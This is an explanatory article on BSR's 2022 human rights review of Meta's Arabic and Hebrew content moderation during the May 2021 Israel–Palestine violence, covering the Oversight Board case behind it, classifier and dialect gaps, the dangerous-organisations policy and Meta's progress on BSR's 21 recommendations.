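# 7amleh and the BSR human rights report on Meta's moderation in May 2021

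## Why Meta commissioned the report and how BSR did its work

In September 2022 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) published a human rights review of how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled Arabic and Hebrew content during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta, the American company that owns the three services, commissioned it. BSR found that Meta had harmed the rights of Palestinian users, described the bias it found as unintentional, and made 21 recommendations. Work of this kind is called human rights due diligence, a company's process for finding, addressing and reporting the harm it does to people's rights.

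BSR is a sustainable business network and consultancy that had more than 300 member companies in 2022. Its client was called Facebook, Inc. when the work began and changed its name to Meta on 28 October 2021.

Meta created the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and in 2024 promised it at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026).

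7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a non-profit that works for Palestinian digital rights. It does research, trains activists and campaigns to change company and government policies. Its *About Us* page discloses, as Israeli law requires, that most of its money comes from "foreign governmental entities".

### The events of May 2021

Protests began in mid-April 2021 over Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem where Palestinian families faced eviction from disputed homes. Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers on 7 May. On 10 May Israeli forces raided the mosque and injured hundreds of worshippers. The Al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, then gave Israel until 6 p.m. to withdraw its soldiers from the mosque and Sheikh Jarrah. After the deadline, the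 Brigades and other armed groups fired rockets at Jerusalem. Eleven days of fighting followed, with more rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire on 20 May.

BSR set a chronology of Meta's side beside these events:

| Date (2021) | At Meta |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Meta makes Jerusalem a "temporary high-risk location", where it applies stricter rules to veiled threats and to calls to bring weapons |
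| 5–6 May | A worldwide fault stops Instagram users from posting stories that reshare other posts |
| 11–12 May | Meta learns that its systems are blocking the hashtag #AlAqsa, and publishes a reason the next day |
| 12 May | A dedicated crisis response team starts work |
| 13 May | Meta extends the high-risk status to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza |
| 14–20 May | Civil society groups write to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech, rising antisemitism and content contributing to violence on all sides |
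| 21 May | Palestinian journalists report blocked WhatsApp accounts |
| 27 May | The crisis response team closes |

Users complained of deleted posts, suspended accounts and posts that suddenly reached almost nobody. On 21 May 7amleh (2021) announced a report based on more than 500 submissions it had received from users between 6 and 19 May. The figure shows that complaints were numerous, but it is not a count of wrongful removals by Meta, because it covers several companies' platforms and 7amleh's report also dealt with Hebrew-language hate speech against Palestinians and Arabs. It also cannot be used to calculate the share of Palestinian posts that Meta took down, because users chose whether to submit complaints.

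Through a campaign called #StopSilencingPalestine, 18 organisations and more than 50 artists, journalists and human rights defenders called for an independent review of Meta's moderation, Rima Sghaier wrote for TIMEP, a Middle East policy institute. Human Rights Watch also investigated in 2021. Its later report, *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023), says it warned at the time that Meta was "silencing many people arbitrarily and without explanation".

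### One post, from report to appeal

On 10 May a Facebook user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared a post from Al Jazeera's Arabic page. The post contained the text of the Al-Qassam ultimatum and a photo of two masked men in the Brigades' headbands. The user added one word, "Ooh". The Oversight Board's September 2021 decision, *Shared Al Jazeera post*, recounts what happened next, and most of the terms in BSR's report come up in that account.

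A post can come to Meta's attention because a user reports it or because software finds it first. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described the second method, proactive detection, as one of the main uses of artificial intelligence in the company's moderation. It depends on classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break a particular rule. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a model makes the prediction and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Meta uses the reviewers' decisions to train the model further. The Egyptian user's post came to Meta's attention through a report by someone else in Egypt, who picked "terrorism" from Facebook's list of reasons.

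The rule at issue was the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) policy, which in 2021 Meta usually called Dangerous Individuals and Organizations. Meta designates certain groups and people as dangerous, often on the basis of national terrorist lists, and restricts what users may post about them. Both the Al-Qassam Brigades and their spokesman were on its list. In 2021 the policy barred "praise", "support" and "representation" of the most serious category, with exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta kept its definitions of those three words confidential until 22 June of that year. Its moderators also treated quoting a designated person as support unless the user explicitly stated a different intent, and users had no way of knowing this. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* now uses "glorification" instead of "praise", and the company still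 removes posts by default when the intent is unclear.

An Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed the post under this policy. The user appealed, but because of what Facebook called a routing error, the appeal went to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who did not speak Arabic. Working from an automated translation, the reviewer upheld the removal. Facebook could not tell the Board why either moderator made their decision, because moderators do not have to record their reasons.

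After the removal, Meta let the user read Facebook but not post for three days, and barred them from broadcasting live or buying advertising for 30 days. Meta records violations as strikes against an account, which can add up to restrictions or suspension. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in 2024, a first strike normally brings only a warning, a seventh brings a one-day ban on creating content, and strikes from the tenth onward bring a 30-day ban. For DOI violations, users can lose access to live video and advertising from the first strike. BSR noted that Meta told users when it had penalized them by making their accounts harder to find by search, but not when it had placed their posts lower in other people's feeds.

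As a last resort, the user appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the case, Facebook reviewed the post again, concluded that the caption was neutral and restored the post. Al Jazeera's original had stayed up throughout. Cross-check, an extra layer of review that Facebook gives some high-profile accounts, covered Al Jazeera's page but not an ordinary user who shared from it.

BSR calls an error of this sort over-enforcement: wrongly removing content or wrongly penalising an account. Under-enforcement is the reverse, a failure to remove content, or to penalise an account, that breaks the rules. (The process itself is now changing. In Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) the company describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people keeping the most consequential decisions.)

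### The Board's recommendation and Meta's commission

The Board agreed that the removal was wrong, but one case could not settle the larger allegation, made in some of the 26 public comments, that Facebook took down Palestinian and Arabic content disproportionately. The Board also noted criticism that Facebook left up incitement against Israeli civilians. It asked Facebook how many official and unofficial removal requests it had received from Israel over the conflict. Facebook replied that it had received no valid legal request about this post and declined to provide the rest of the information.

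The Board therefore recommended that Facebook commission a thorough, public examination by an independent body with no ties to either side of the conflict. The examination was to determine whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including where it used automation. It was to cover incitement against any target, the treatment of Palestinian content, and users both inside and outside Israel and the occupied territories. The Board did not define bias, as BSR later pointed out, so BSR had to choose its own definition.

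In a reply added on 14 October to its *Oversight Board Selects a case related to an Al Jazeera post* (2021), Meta committed to implementing the recommendation in full, named BSR and promised publication in the first quarter of 2022.

Meta's director of human rights, Miranda Sissons, presented the commission as following the Board's recommendation in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*. Meta's formal response, Meta (2022), adds that planning for a "rapid" exercise had begun before the Board made its recommendation, and its final update, Meta (2025), repeats this. The accounts differ slightly but are compatible, since BSR dates its commission to September 2021, the same month as the Board's decision. The earlier planning may help explain why the Board asked for a thorough examination but Meta commissioned a rapid one.

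### What BSR examined

BSR measured Meta against the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are voluntary, and Meta had recommitted itself to them in March 2021, two months before the violence. Under them, companies should avoid infringing people's rights, address any harm they are involved in and provide a remedy. BSR cited Principles 20 to 22 in particular, under which companies should track how well their responses work, tell the public enough to judge those responses, and help repair the harm.

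The central term is "adverse human rights impact", an act or omission that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. It does not imply a breach of law. Because the term is defined by effect, BSR could find such an impact without showing that anyone at Meta intended it.

BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and drew on:

- interviews with Meta staff, and related internal materials;
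- interviews with affected people and organisations in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, and their public correspondence with Meta;
- internal Meta data, including analyses of Arabic and Hebrew "jobs" (moderation cases) from Israel or Palestine, and of enforcement by human reviewers and by automated systems;
- individual cases of removed content and restricted accounts;
- publicly available information.

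The interviews and case reading came first. BSR used quantitative data to understand what had happened on the platforms and to check the trends suggested by its qualitative research. Its ten-page report does not give the number of interviews, the size of the case samples, or the method for selecting the cases.

The report came out in Arabic, English and Hebrew on 22 September 2022, about five months after BSR finished it and almost six months after the end of the quarter Meta had promised. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced the publication for BSR in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*. By then, organisations in the region had publicly demanded the report's release.

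### The limits of the method

Meta said it chose rapid due diligence over a full human rights impact assessment so that the project could start and finish quickly. The rapid exercise on Israel and Palestine still took longer than BSR's full assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which ran from May to September 2018.

BSR examined only the May 2021 crisis, not Meta's wider role in the region. Its case samples came from Israel or Palestine, a narrower area than the Board had asked for, so they would have excluded the Egyptian user's post that prompted the Board's recommendation. BSR did, however, interview people in other countries.

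A harder problem was that BSR had no "ground truth", meaning a known correct rate of enforcement to compare with the actual one. Suppose Meta removed five in every thousand Arabic posts and one in every thousand Hebrew posts (the numbers are invented). The gap might come from mistakes in Arabic, from missed violations in Hebrew, or from a real difference in how often people broke the rules. Telling these apart would require knowing how common violating content was in each language in Israel and Palestine. Meta had such estimates only for whole markets, such as the Arabic-speaking one, not by country. So when BSR writes of over-enforcement and under-enforcement, it means that it found instances of each, and it did not try to say what the right rates would have been.

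BSR published none of the underlying data because it judged that the data did not meet the "quality, confidence, and assurability requirements" for formal disclosure. BSR also states that its conclusions are not an audit, a certification or legal advice, and it drew no conclusion on whether Meta had met its legal obligations.

Meta was both the client and the main source of internal evidence. BSR's disclaimer states that its conclusions hold only so far as the information it received was accurate and complete. Facebook had also paid for BSR's Myanmar assessment, and according to Meta's *Oversight Board Human Rights Review*, BSR had advised on the design of the Oversight Board and later did a follow-up review for the Board. Meta appears on BSR's current list of members. BSR wrote in the Myanmar report that it had kept editorial control over the contents, but the 2022 report has no such sentence.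 The Board had asked for a reviewer unconnected to either side of the conflict, and BSR's history with Meta does not conflict with that request. On its independence from Meta, BSR says only that it does not act as a representative of its members.

Still, no outside group could have done this work without Meta's cooperation. 7amleh and Human Rights Watch could collect the cases that users brought to them, but they could not question the staff who ran the classifiers or compare enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew. BSR's dependence on Meta affects some conclusions more than others. Any files Meta left out would not change a finding that a post was wrongly removed, but they could undermine a statement that BSR found no sign of something, such as deliberate bias.

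Meta wrote in a footnote to its response that publication did not mean the company agreed with BSR's findings or methodology.

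## What BSR found about Arabic and Hebrew moderation

BSR began its analysis with what Meta had done well in May 2021. It had set up a crisis response team, prioritized the risk of imminent violence, and reversed mistakes when users appealed. Meta had also tried to keep its restrictions on posts necessary and proportionate, in line with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

BSR nevertheless concluded that Meta's actions "appear to have had an adverse human rights impact" on Palestinian users. It found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages, but not in equal measure:

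- Over-enforcement was greater in Arabic, per user.
- Proactive detection rates were "significantly higher" for potentially violating Arabic content than for Hebrew.
- Under-enforcement was greater in Hebrew.

The first two findings come from Meta's internal data. The third comes from documents and staff interviews, because Meta had no measure of under-enforcement. Users can appeal a wrongful removal, which leaves a record, but there is no record of a violating post that nobody reports or detects. The finding about Hebrew is therefore less certain, although the gaps in Meta's Hebrew moderation make it plausible.

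BSR gave no figures for any of the three. The Intercept's *Facebook Report Concludes Company Censorship Violated Palestinian Human Rights* (2022) put the result more strongly, reporting that Meta had deleted Arabic content "at a far greater rate" than Hebrew posts. BSR had compared wrongful removals and detection rather than total deletions.

### What a per-user gap can prove

An example shows how much depends on this distinction. All the numbers are invented.

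| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 million | 6 million |
| Wrongful removals | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrongful removals per million users | 1,000 | 250 |
| All removal decisions | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of decisions that were wrong | 10% | 10% |

Arabic-speaking users here have four times as many posts wrongly removed per person as Hebrew-speaking users. Each decision is equally likely to be right in either language, so the whole gap arises because Meta removes 10,000 posts per million Arabic-speaking users and 2,500 per million Hebrew-speaking users.

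That could mean that Arabic speakers broke the rules more often, or that Meta searched Arabic posts more thoroughly. BSR had evidence that Meta searched unevenly, but it could not work out how much of the gap this explained without violation rates for each group. BSR also adjusted only for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, not for how much each group posted.

The same difficulty arises in studies of bank lending. A lower approval rate for minority applicants may reflect discrimination or a difference in creditworthiness. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) calls this difficulty the "denominator problem".

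Another method compares how often decisions are right, as in the last row of the table. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) credits this "outcome test" to the economist Gary Becker and warns that it can mislead too. If a larger share of the Arabic posts were blatant violations, which are easy to judge, then applying the same standard to both languages would produce a lower error rate in Arabic. Equal error rates could therefore hide harsher treatment of borderline Arabic posts.

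A per-user gap shows which group loses more legitimate speech per person. This matters because the review defines harm by its effect on people, but the gap could exist even if Meta judged Arabic as accurately as Hebrew and held both to the same standard. To assess accuracy, BSR relied on what it learned about Meta's classifiers and reviewers.

### Classifiers, dialects and reviewers

In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no functioning equivalent in Hebrew. BSR attributed the difference in proactive detection between the two languages largely to this gap and to Meta's policies on designated terrorist organisations.

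Meta's moderation depended heavily on automated detection. Human Rights Watch (2021) cited company figures for April to June 2021, in which automated tools found 99.7% of potential DOI violations before any person flagged them. For hate speech, the figure was 97.6% on Facebook and 95.1% on Instagram. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta had to rely more on people to find violations. As a result, Hebrew speakers probably had fewer innocent posts removed, but people targeted by Hebrew incitement, including Palestinians, had less protection.

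Meta also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the violence. BSR did not say how many, or why they left. Then the number of cases rose to as much as ten times the usual level on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. (By September 2022 Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier.)

The main problem with Arabic moderation was accuracy. Spoken Arabic varies greatly between countries, and people often post as they speak. BSR thought Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, partly because it is less common.

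The other reason was the training data. If a reviewer misreads a harmless Palestinian expression and removes the post, the post becomes a training example of a violation. A classifier trained on enough such examples will flag other posts that use the expression, and may send them to reviewers who do not understand it either. Meta may not have been sending Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers were likely to know the language and the context.

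BSR presented these as possible causes for Meta to investigate further. It wrote in one passage that the classifiers "may" have higher error rates on Palestinian Arabic, and in another that they are "likely" less accurate. It reported no test of its own.

Internal Facebook documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, support the explanation. According to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, most Arabic review took place in Casablanca, and one document described errors on content from outside North Africa as "virtually guaranteed". It also included a warning that staff "barely have enough content to train and maintain the Arabic classifier".

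A widely quoted number from the same documents is less useful. WIRED reported that algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, attributed the 77% to human moderators. Neither account makes clear whether 77% of flags were wrong or 77% of harmless posts were flagged, and Facebook told WIRED that the figure was incorrect.

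Researchers can now test Palestinian Arabic separately. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) includes it among six varieties in a set of queries that native speakers labelled safe or unsafe. The labellers agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments, found that pooled Arabic scores hide differences between dialects, which supports BSR's concern about a single Arabic classifier. But a model adapted to Moroccan Arabic had no clear advantage on Moroccan comments in particular, so building a classifier for each dialect may not solve the problem.

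### The #AlAqsa block, false strikes and lost reach

BSR traced the blocking of #AlAqsa to one employee of an outsourcing contractor, who added it while updating a list of blocked hashtags from US Treasury terms that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, a Palestinian armed group. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to post about the police raids on Al-Aqsa Mosque. BSR blamed a lack of oversight at Meta, and recommended that Meta check the quality of additions to the list and have its own staff approve them.

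Internal messages seen by BuzzFeed News show that Instagram also deleted posts, which the list does not explain. An employee who complained about the removal of an infographic on the mosque learned that it was taken down for mentioning "alaqsa", supposedly a designated organisation. A member of the team responsible for the policy replied that removals based only on the mosque's name were "enforcement errors". A spokesperson attributed the restrictions to human error and denied that any government had requested them.

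Other mistaken removals were unrelated to the hashtag. Human Rights Watch described one case in which Instagram removed a photo of a building. The caption said the building had been the user's family home before Israeli missiles struck it. Instagram classed the post as "hate speech or symbols" and restored it after a complaint.

A wrongful removal could also bring a strike. BSR considered these "false" strikes a key problem of May 2021 because they added up to penalties that made accounts and posts harder to find. A successful appeal cancels the strike, but BSR found that false strikes stayed on the accounts of users who had not appealed. It judged the harm especially serious for activists and journalists, who needed to reach people during the fighting.

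BSR gave three possible explanations for the sudden drop in reach that many users reported: strikes, the Instagram faults of 5 and 6 May, and emergency "break-the-glass" measures that deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content, whatever its viewpoint. Human Rights Watch had noted in October 2021 that Facebook had not publicly acknowledged any special measures for the conflict beyond its operations centre. BSR did not estimate how much each factor contributed to the drop.

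### Why the DOI policy fell harder on Palestinians

Even perfectly accurate enforcement of the DOI policy would have affected Palestinians more than Israelis. Hamas governed Gaza and was on Meta's list, and some Palestinian political candidates belonged to designated organisations. The policy had no exception for praise of what such an organisation did as a government. As a hypothetical example, a Gazan who praised Hamas for reopening a clinic could break the rules, while an Israeli who praised the Israeli government for the same thing would not. DOI violations also carried particularly heavy penalties.

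The list reflected American priorities. US law forbids "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations designated by the Secretary of State, and BSR noted that terrorism designations around the world focus disproportionately on Muslims. The Intercept published a leaked copy of Facebook's list in *Revealed* in October 2021, and counted more than 4,000 people and groups on it. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries cited a US Treasury sanctions list as their source. Terrorism entries made up 70% of the strictest tier, and these were mostly Middle Eastern and South Asian names. Facebook replied that its definition of terrorism took no account of religion or region, and that its highest tiers also included more than 250 white supremacist groups.

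The leaked rules show that Meta could have banned less praise. They let users praise the non-violent actions of a second tier of groups, mostly rebels who fought governments rather than civilians. BSR recommended that Meta consider dropping the ban on praise altogether and restricting only support and representation.

There is disagreement about how much of the policy was legally required. BSR accepted that Meta must obey US law, but attributed the effect on Palestinians partly to "Meta’s interpretation of legal obligations". Human Rights Watch argued that, as far as is publicly known, US law does not bar listed groups from using free, openly available platforms. BSR did not settle the question, but asked Meta to explain publicly how it understood its legal duties.

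Civil society groups also told BSR that Meta had left some violent Israeli extremist groups off the list. BSR said such omissions could result in discrimination, though it did not think the numbers of Israeli and Palestinian entries had to match.

In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) found that Arab users may read Facebook's rules differently from the company. They collected 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had deleted, and asked ten Arab annotators to judge each one against a translated summary of Facebook's standards. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found one in 33%. The annotators were more willing to remove attacks on Jews or other religious groups than posts supporting Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups.

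The study is better evidence of a gap between Meta's policy and its users' views than of mistakes in applying the policy, and its figures are not an error rate for Meta. One of the researchers recruited participants through a personal Facebook account, only 4% of the responses came from Palestine, and there were no Hebrew posts for comparison. In addition, 41% of the posts concerned Palestinian "resistance" groups and their leaders, and the summary did not say which groups Meta had designated. Annotators could therefore see a prayer for the late founder of Hamas as ordinary decency where Meta saw support for terrorism.

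### The rights affected and the finding on bias

BSR listed these main harms to human rights, which affected people on more than one side:

- **Freedom of expression:** Meta wrongly removed posts and penalised accounts.
- **Freedom of assembly and association:** users were less able to organise online.
- **Freedom from incitement:** Meta left up posts that incited violence.
- **Bodily security:** Meta left up posts that organised violence.
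- **Non-discrimination:** Meta's actions affected Arabic speakers differently.
- **Access to remedy:** people lost access to posts that might have helped them in later proceedings.

For Palestinian users BSR also named political participation.

The Oversight Board had asked whether Meta moderated without bias. BSR distinguished between intentional bias, meaning deliberately treating some people differently, and unintentional bias, meaning policies or processes that look neutral, or exist for legal compliance, but affect some people differently.

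BSR did not identify intentional bias, either in Meta as a whole or among individual employees. It found no evidence of racial, ethnic, national or religious hostility in the teams that governed content, and no evidence that Meta had designed or applied policies to help or harm a particular group. It added that Meta employed people with varied backgrounds and views on the conflict. This diversity is weak evidence against intentional bias, since a diverse workforce can still apply a policy that someone else designed with a bias.

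BSR found unintentional bias in both Meta's rules and the system that enforced them. Allison-Hope and colleagues attributed this bias to both Meta's own practices, such as poor routing of Arabic posts, and outside pressures, such as compliance with US law.

The evidence of bias is stronger for the rules than for their enforcement. The DOI policy restricts praise of the party governing Gaza but not praise of the government of Israel, and anyone can see this without knowing how often either population breaks the rules. On enforcement, BSR could not rule out a difference in violation rates, so it wrote only that the differences between the Arabic and Hebrew systems "may have resulted in unintentional bias".

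BSR's definition of intentional bias depends on purpose. The definition does not separately address a company that knows its system works worse for one group and is slow to fix it.

### Harm to Israelis, Jewish communities and others

BSR found that Meta's platforms carried hate speech and incitement against Palestinians, Arab Israelis, Jewish Israelis and Jewish communities abroad. Meta failed to remove material that included incitement to violence against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and restricted their accounts. BSR thought Meta's policies might not adequately cover praise for violence that has no particular target.

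Antisemitism was harder to assess because Meta recorded the severity tier of hate speech but not whom it attacked. Meta therefore could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021. Organisations that monitor antisemitism had recorded clear violations that Meta neither detected nor removed. BSR could not verify their data independently, but its own analysis suggested that moderators lacked the cultural knowledge to recognise such content and that Meta had too little capacity in some languages, including small European ones.

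People interviewed by BSR reported that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to incite violence and coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis and on Israeli journalists. Press investigations at the time support their account. *Mob violence against Palestinians fueled by groups on WhatsApp*, a New York Times story republished by Jordan News, reports that the Times and FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, counted at least 100 new WhatsApp groups created to commit violence against Palestinians. On 12 May, messages in such groups called people to a street clash in Bat Yam, a town on the Israeli coast, where a mob pulled a man they took to be an Arab from his car and beat him unconscious. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *The camera attracts violence* (2021) describes far-right groups harassing and assaulting Israeli reporters.

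A Hebrew classifier would not have caught these messages, because WhatsApp encrypts them and cannot read them. The company told the Times that it acted when people reported accounts and that it had removed some of the accounts involved.

WhatsApp also blocked people who had done nothing wrong. TRT World reported that the Associated Press had contacted 17 journalists in Gaza who lost access to their accounts after the ceasefire, and that 12 of them had belonged to a group that distributed information related to Hamas. Al Jazeera's chief correspondent in Gaza said in The Republic's *Gaza-based journalists in Hamas chat blocked from WhatsApp* that journalists joined such groups only to get information for their work. BSR concluded that WhatsApp had been right to act against the groups but had unintentionally disabled some journalists' and academics' accounts. WhatsApp restored those accounts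 once it learned of the mistake.

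## What Meta did with the 21 recommendations

When BSR's report came out in September 2022, Meta committed to implementing ten of the 21 recommendations, accepted four in part, said it would assess whether six were feasible, and declined one. It published progress updates in September 2023, September 2024 and December 2025. Meta's responses and updates cover Facebook and Instagram. They apply to WhatsApp, where Meta had mistakenly blocked journalists, only when Meta explicitly says so.

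In all three updates, Meta repeated its disclaimer that publication did not mean it admitted or accepted BSR's findings. The disclaimer also covered the steps Meta took in response, so the company could fix a problem without conceding that BSR was right about it.

The table groups the recommendations by subject. The last column gives the status Meta had assigned by December 2025 and the year it did so.

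| Subject | No. | What BSR asked Meta to do | 2022 answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI policy and rules on violence | 1 | Review whether to restrict more praise of violence | Yes | Complete, 2024 |
| | 2 | Review whether to restrict only "support" and "representation" | Yes | Complete, 2023 |
| | 3 | Review the listing of dead historical figures | Yes | Complete, 2024 |
| | 4 | Match DOI strikes to the seriousness of the violation | Assessing | Complete, 2024 |
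| | 19 | Consult on and publicly explain its duties under US terrorism law | In part | Complete, 2023 |
| | 20 | Fund public research on those duties | No | No action |
| Notice to users | 5 | Explain how a post broke the rules when giving a strike | In part | Dropped, 2025 |
| | 6 | Tell users about limits on their accounts | Assessing | Complete, 2023 |
| | 7 | Publish key parts of its guidance to moderators | Assessing | Declined, 2023 |
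| Language capacity | 8 | Work out what reserve staff it needs for Hebrew and Arabic | In part | Complete, 2024 |
| | 9 | Route Arabic posts by dialect or region | Assessing | Complete, 2025 |
| | 10 | Assess whether to build a dialect-specific Arabic classifier | Yes | Complete, 2023 |
| | 11 | Continue work on Hebrew classifiers | Yes | Complete, 2023 |
| Blocklists | 12 | Have its own staff approve contractors' keywords | Yes | Already in place, 2022 |
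| | 13 | Check the quality of new entries | Yes | Already in place, 2022 |
| Government requests and urgent reports | 14 | Publish the number of government reports about legal posts that may break Meta's rules | Yes | In progress |
| | 18 | Add staff and resources to its channels for urgent reports | In part | Complete, 2025 |
| Measurement | 15 | Assess the accuracy of DOI enforcement in Arabic | Yes | Already in place, 2022 |
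| | 16 | Track hate speech by the group it attacks | Assessing | Dropped, 2025 |
| | 17 | Track over- and under-enforcement during a crisis | Yes | Already in place, 2022 |
| Evidence | 21 | Store posts that people may need when seeking a remedy | Assessing | Complete, 2024 |

### How the count reached 16

| Update | Implemented | In progress | No further updates or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2023) | 5 | 10 | 6 |
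| Meta (2024) | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Meta, December 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Meta added six recommendations to the "implemented" column in December 2025, but only two were newly finished, dialect routing and the changes to the urgent channels. Meta had considered the other four, numbers 12, 13, 15 and 17, finished since 2022. It had previously listed them under "no further updates", and said it moved them "for ease of understanding". The move is reasonable for numbers 12 and 13, on blocklists, because Meta had changed its process. For numbers 15 and 17, Meta reported no new step and said only that this was "something we already do".

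Meta calls 16 of the 21 recommendations "fully implemented", but it counts a recommendation as complete once it has finished "full or partial implementation" of its own commitments. Those commitments were sometimes less than BSR had asked for. The 16 include recommendations 8, 18 and 19, which Meta had accepted only in part.

The mismatch is clearest in recommendation 19, which asked Meta to state publicly how it understood its obligations regarding groups on US terrorism lists. Meta marked it complete in 2023, citing its consultations about the DOI policy and its briefings to civil society groups on BSR's review, but did not point to any such statement. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell which parts of the policy Meta believes the law requires, which BSR and Human Rights Watch had pressed it to explain.

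On recommendation 8, Meta wrote in 2024 that its "commitment and approach remain unchanged". It had added moderators or other resources for Hebrew after October 2023, but it did not say what staffing Arabic and Hebrew needed.

Four other recommendations (1, 2, 3 and 10) asked only for a review or an assessment, so Meta could complete them whatever it decided. It closed recommendation 2 in September 2023, when it had finished its review but had not yet issued a new policy. On recommendation 1, it consulted more than 40 experts, changed its rules on gender-based violence and otherwise left its general rules unchanged.

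Seven recommendations (4, 6, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 21) remain after excluding the three partial acceptances, the four reviews and the two existing practices. This stricter count understates Meta's work on the DOI policy, where a review led to new rules.

### The new DOI rules

In January 2024 Meta announced that it would ban "glorification" of designated groups and people instead of "praise". It had consulted more than 100 academics, civil society groups and other experts, and had heard that its definition of praise was too broad. BSR had suggested that Meta consider ending the ban on praise altogether, but Meta kept a narrower ban.

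Meta also allowed more "social and political discourse" about designated groups, including discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. This matters to Palestinians because some of their political candidates belong to such groups.

Meta now uses two tiers:

- **Tier 1** includes groups that organise or advocate violence against civilians. Users may not glorify, support or represent them, and Meta removes references to them when the user's intent is unclear.
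- **Tier 2** includes armed groups that fight states or armies without intentionally targeting civilians. Users may mention these groups and express non-material support, but may not glorify them.

Meta also stopped giving strikes for unclear references to Tier 1 events and ideologies, though it still removes them. It did not mention doing the same for Tier 1 organisations. The Egyptian user who wrote "Ooh" above an Al-Qassam ultimatum in 2021 was referring to an organisation, so a similar post could still bring a strike if a moderator found its meaning unclear.

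Under the new procedure for removing names from the list, a group must no longer be involved in violence or hate, must not be a symbol of them, and must not be on the US government's lists of terrorists or drug kingpins. Meta therefore cannot remove Hamas while the United States lists it as a terrorist group. The same procedure covers dead historical figures.

Meta also revised its rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta used to presume that anyone who applied the word to a designated person was breaking the rules. The Oversight Board advised against this, and the company agreed to change its approach. Moderators are to allow the word in news reporting, neutral discussion and other political discourse. Outside those contexts, they are to remove it when the post also shows a weapon, declares an intention to use or carry one, or refers to a designated attack. In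 March 2026 Meta reported that it had updated its internal guidance but was still finalising the public version.

### Hebrew detection and Arabic dialects

The Hebrew classifier filled the clearest gap BSR had found. Meta had launched it by September 2022, and a year later described it as a tool for finding and acting on hostile speech. Meta also warned that accuracy is harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages, because training a classifier takes large amounts of text.

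BSR also recommended that Meta consider a dialect-specific classifier for Arabic. This could mean a classifier that identifies which dialect a post is written in, or one that detects rule-breaking posts in a particular dialect, such as Palestinian Arabic. Meta's experiments in 2022 were aimed at identifying dialects, to help with routing. In 2023 it analysed the case for a dialect-specific detection classifier, then closed the recommendation with a plan to add dialect identification. None of its three updates reports that it built a detection classifier for Palestinian Arabic or any other dialect.

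Meta launched dialect routing in November 2024, after an assessment that included two years of data. The system identifies a post's dialect and prioritizes moderators who are likely to understand it. Meta had concluded that this would make moderation of "high severity content" more precise.

If software flags a harmless Palestinian expression, routing now lets a moderator who knows the dialect reject the flag, and that decision can improve the next round of training. This would weaken the cycle of errors BSR described, but routing does not help when software deletes a post without human review. Meta wrote that it expected fewer errors, but gave no error rates from before and after the launch.

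Meta has also checked the training data of the classifiers used to detect DOI violations in videos. The Oversight Board had asked for this check in a case about Sudan. In March 2026 Meta said it had worked to correct under-representation in the data and would share more about the review with the Board confidentially. Its statement gives no result for Palestinian Arabic.

### Blocklists, penalties, urgent reports and evidence

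Of Meta's changes, the blocklist change most directly addresses the problem it was meant to fix. In 2021 a contractor's employee could block #AlAqsa without approval from Meta. Contractors now have to submit keywords to Meta's own expert teams. Meta wrote in 2023 that it knew of no comparable error since.

Meta also softened its penalties. From February 2023, Facebook users normally lost the ability to post at the seventh strike instead of the second, which limited the damage a few false strikes could do. Facebook added messages explaining removals and connected more of its services to a page where users can see restrictions on their accounts.

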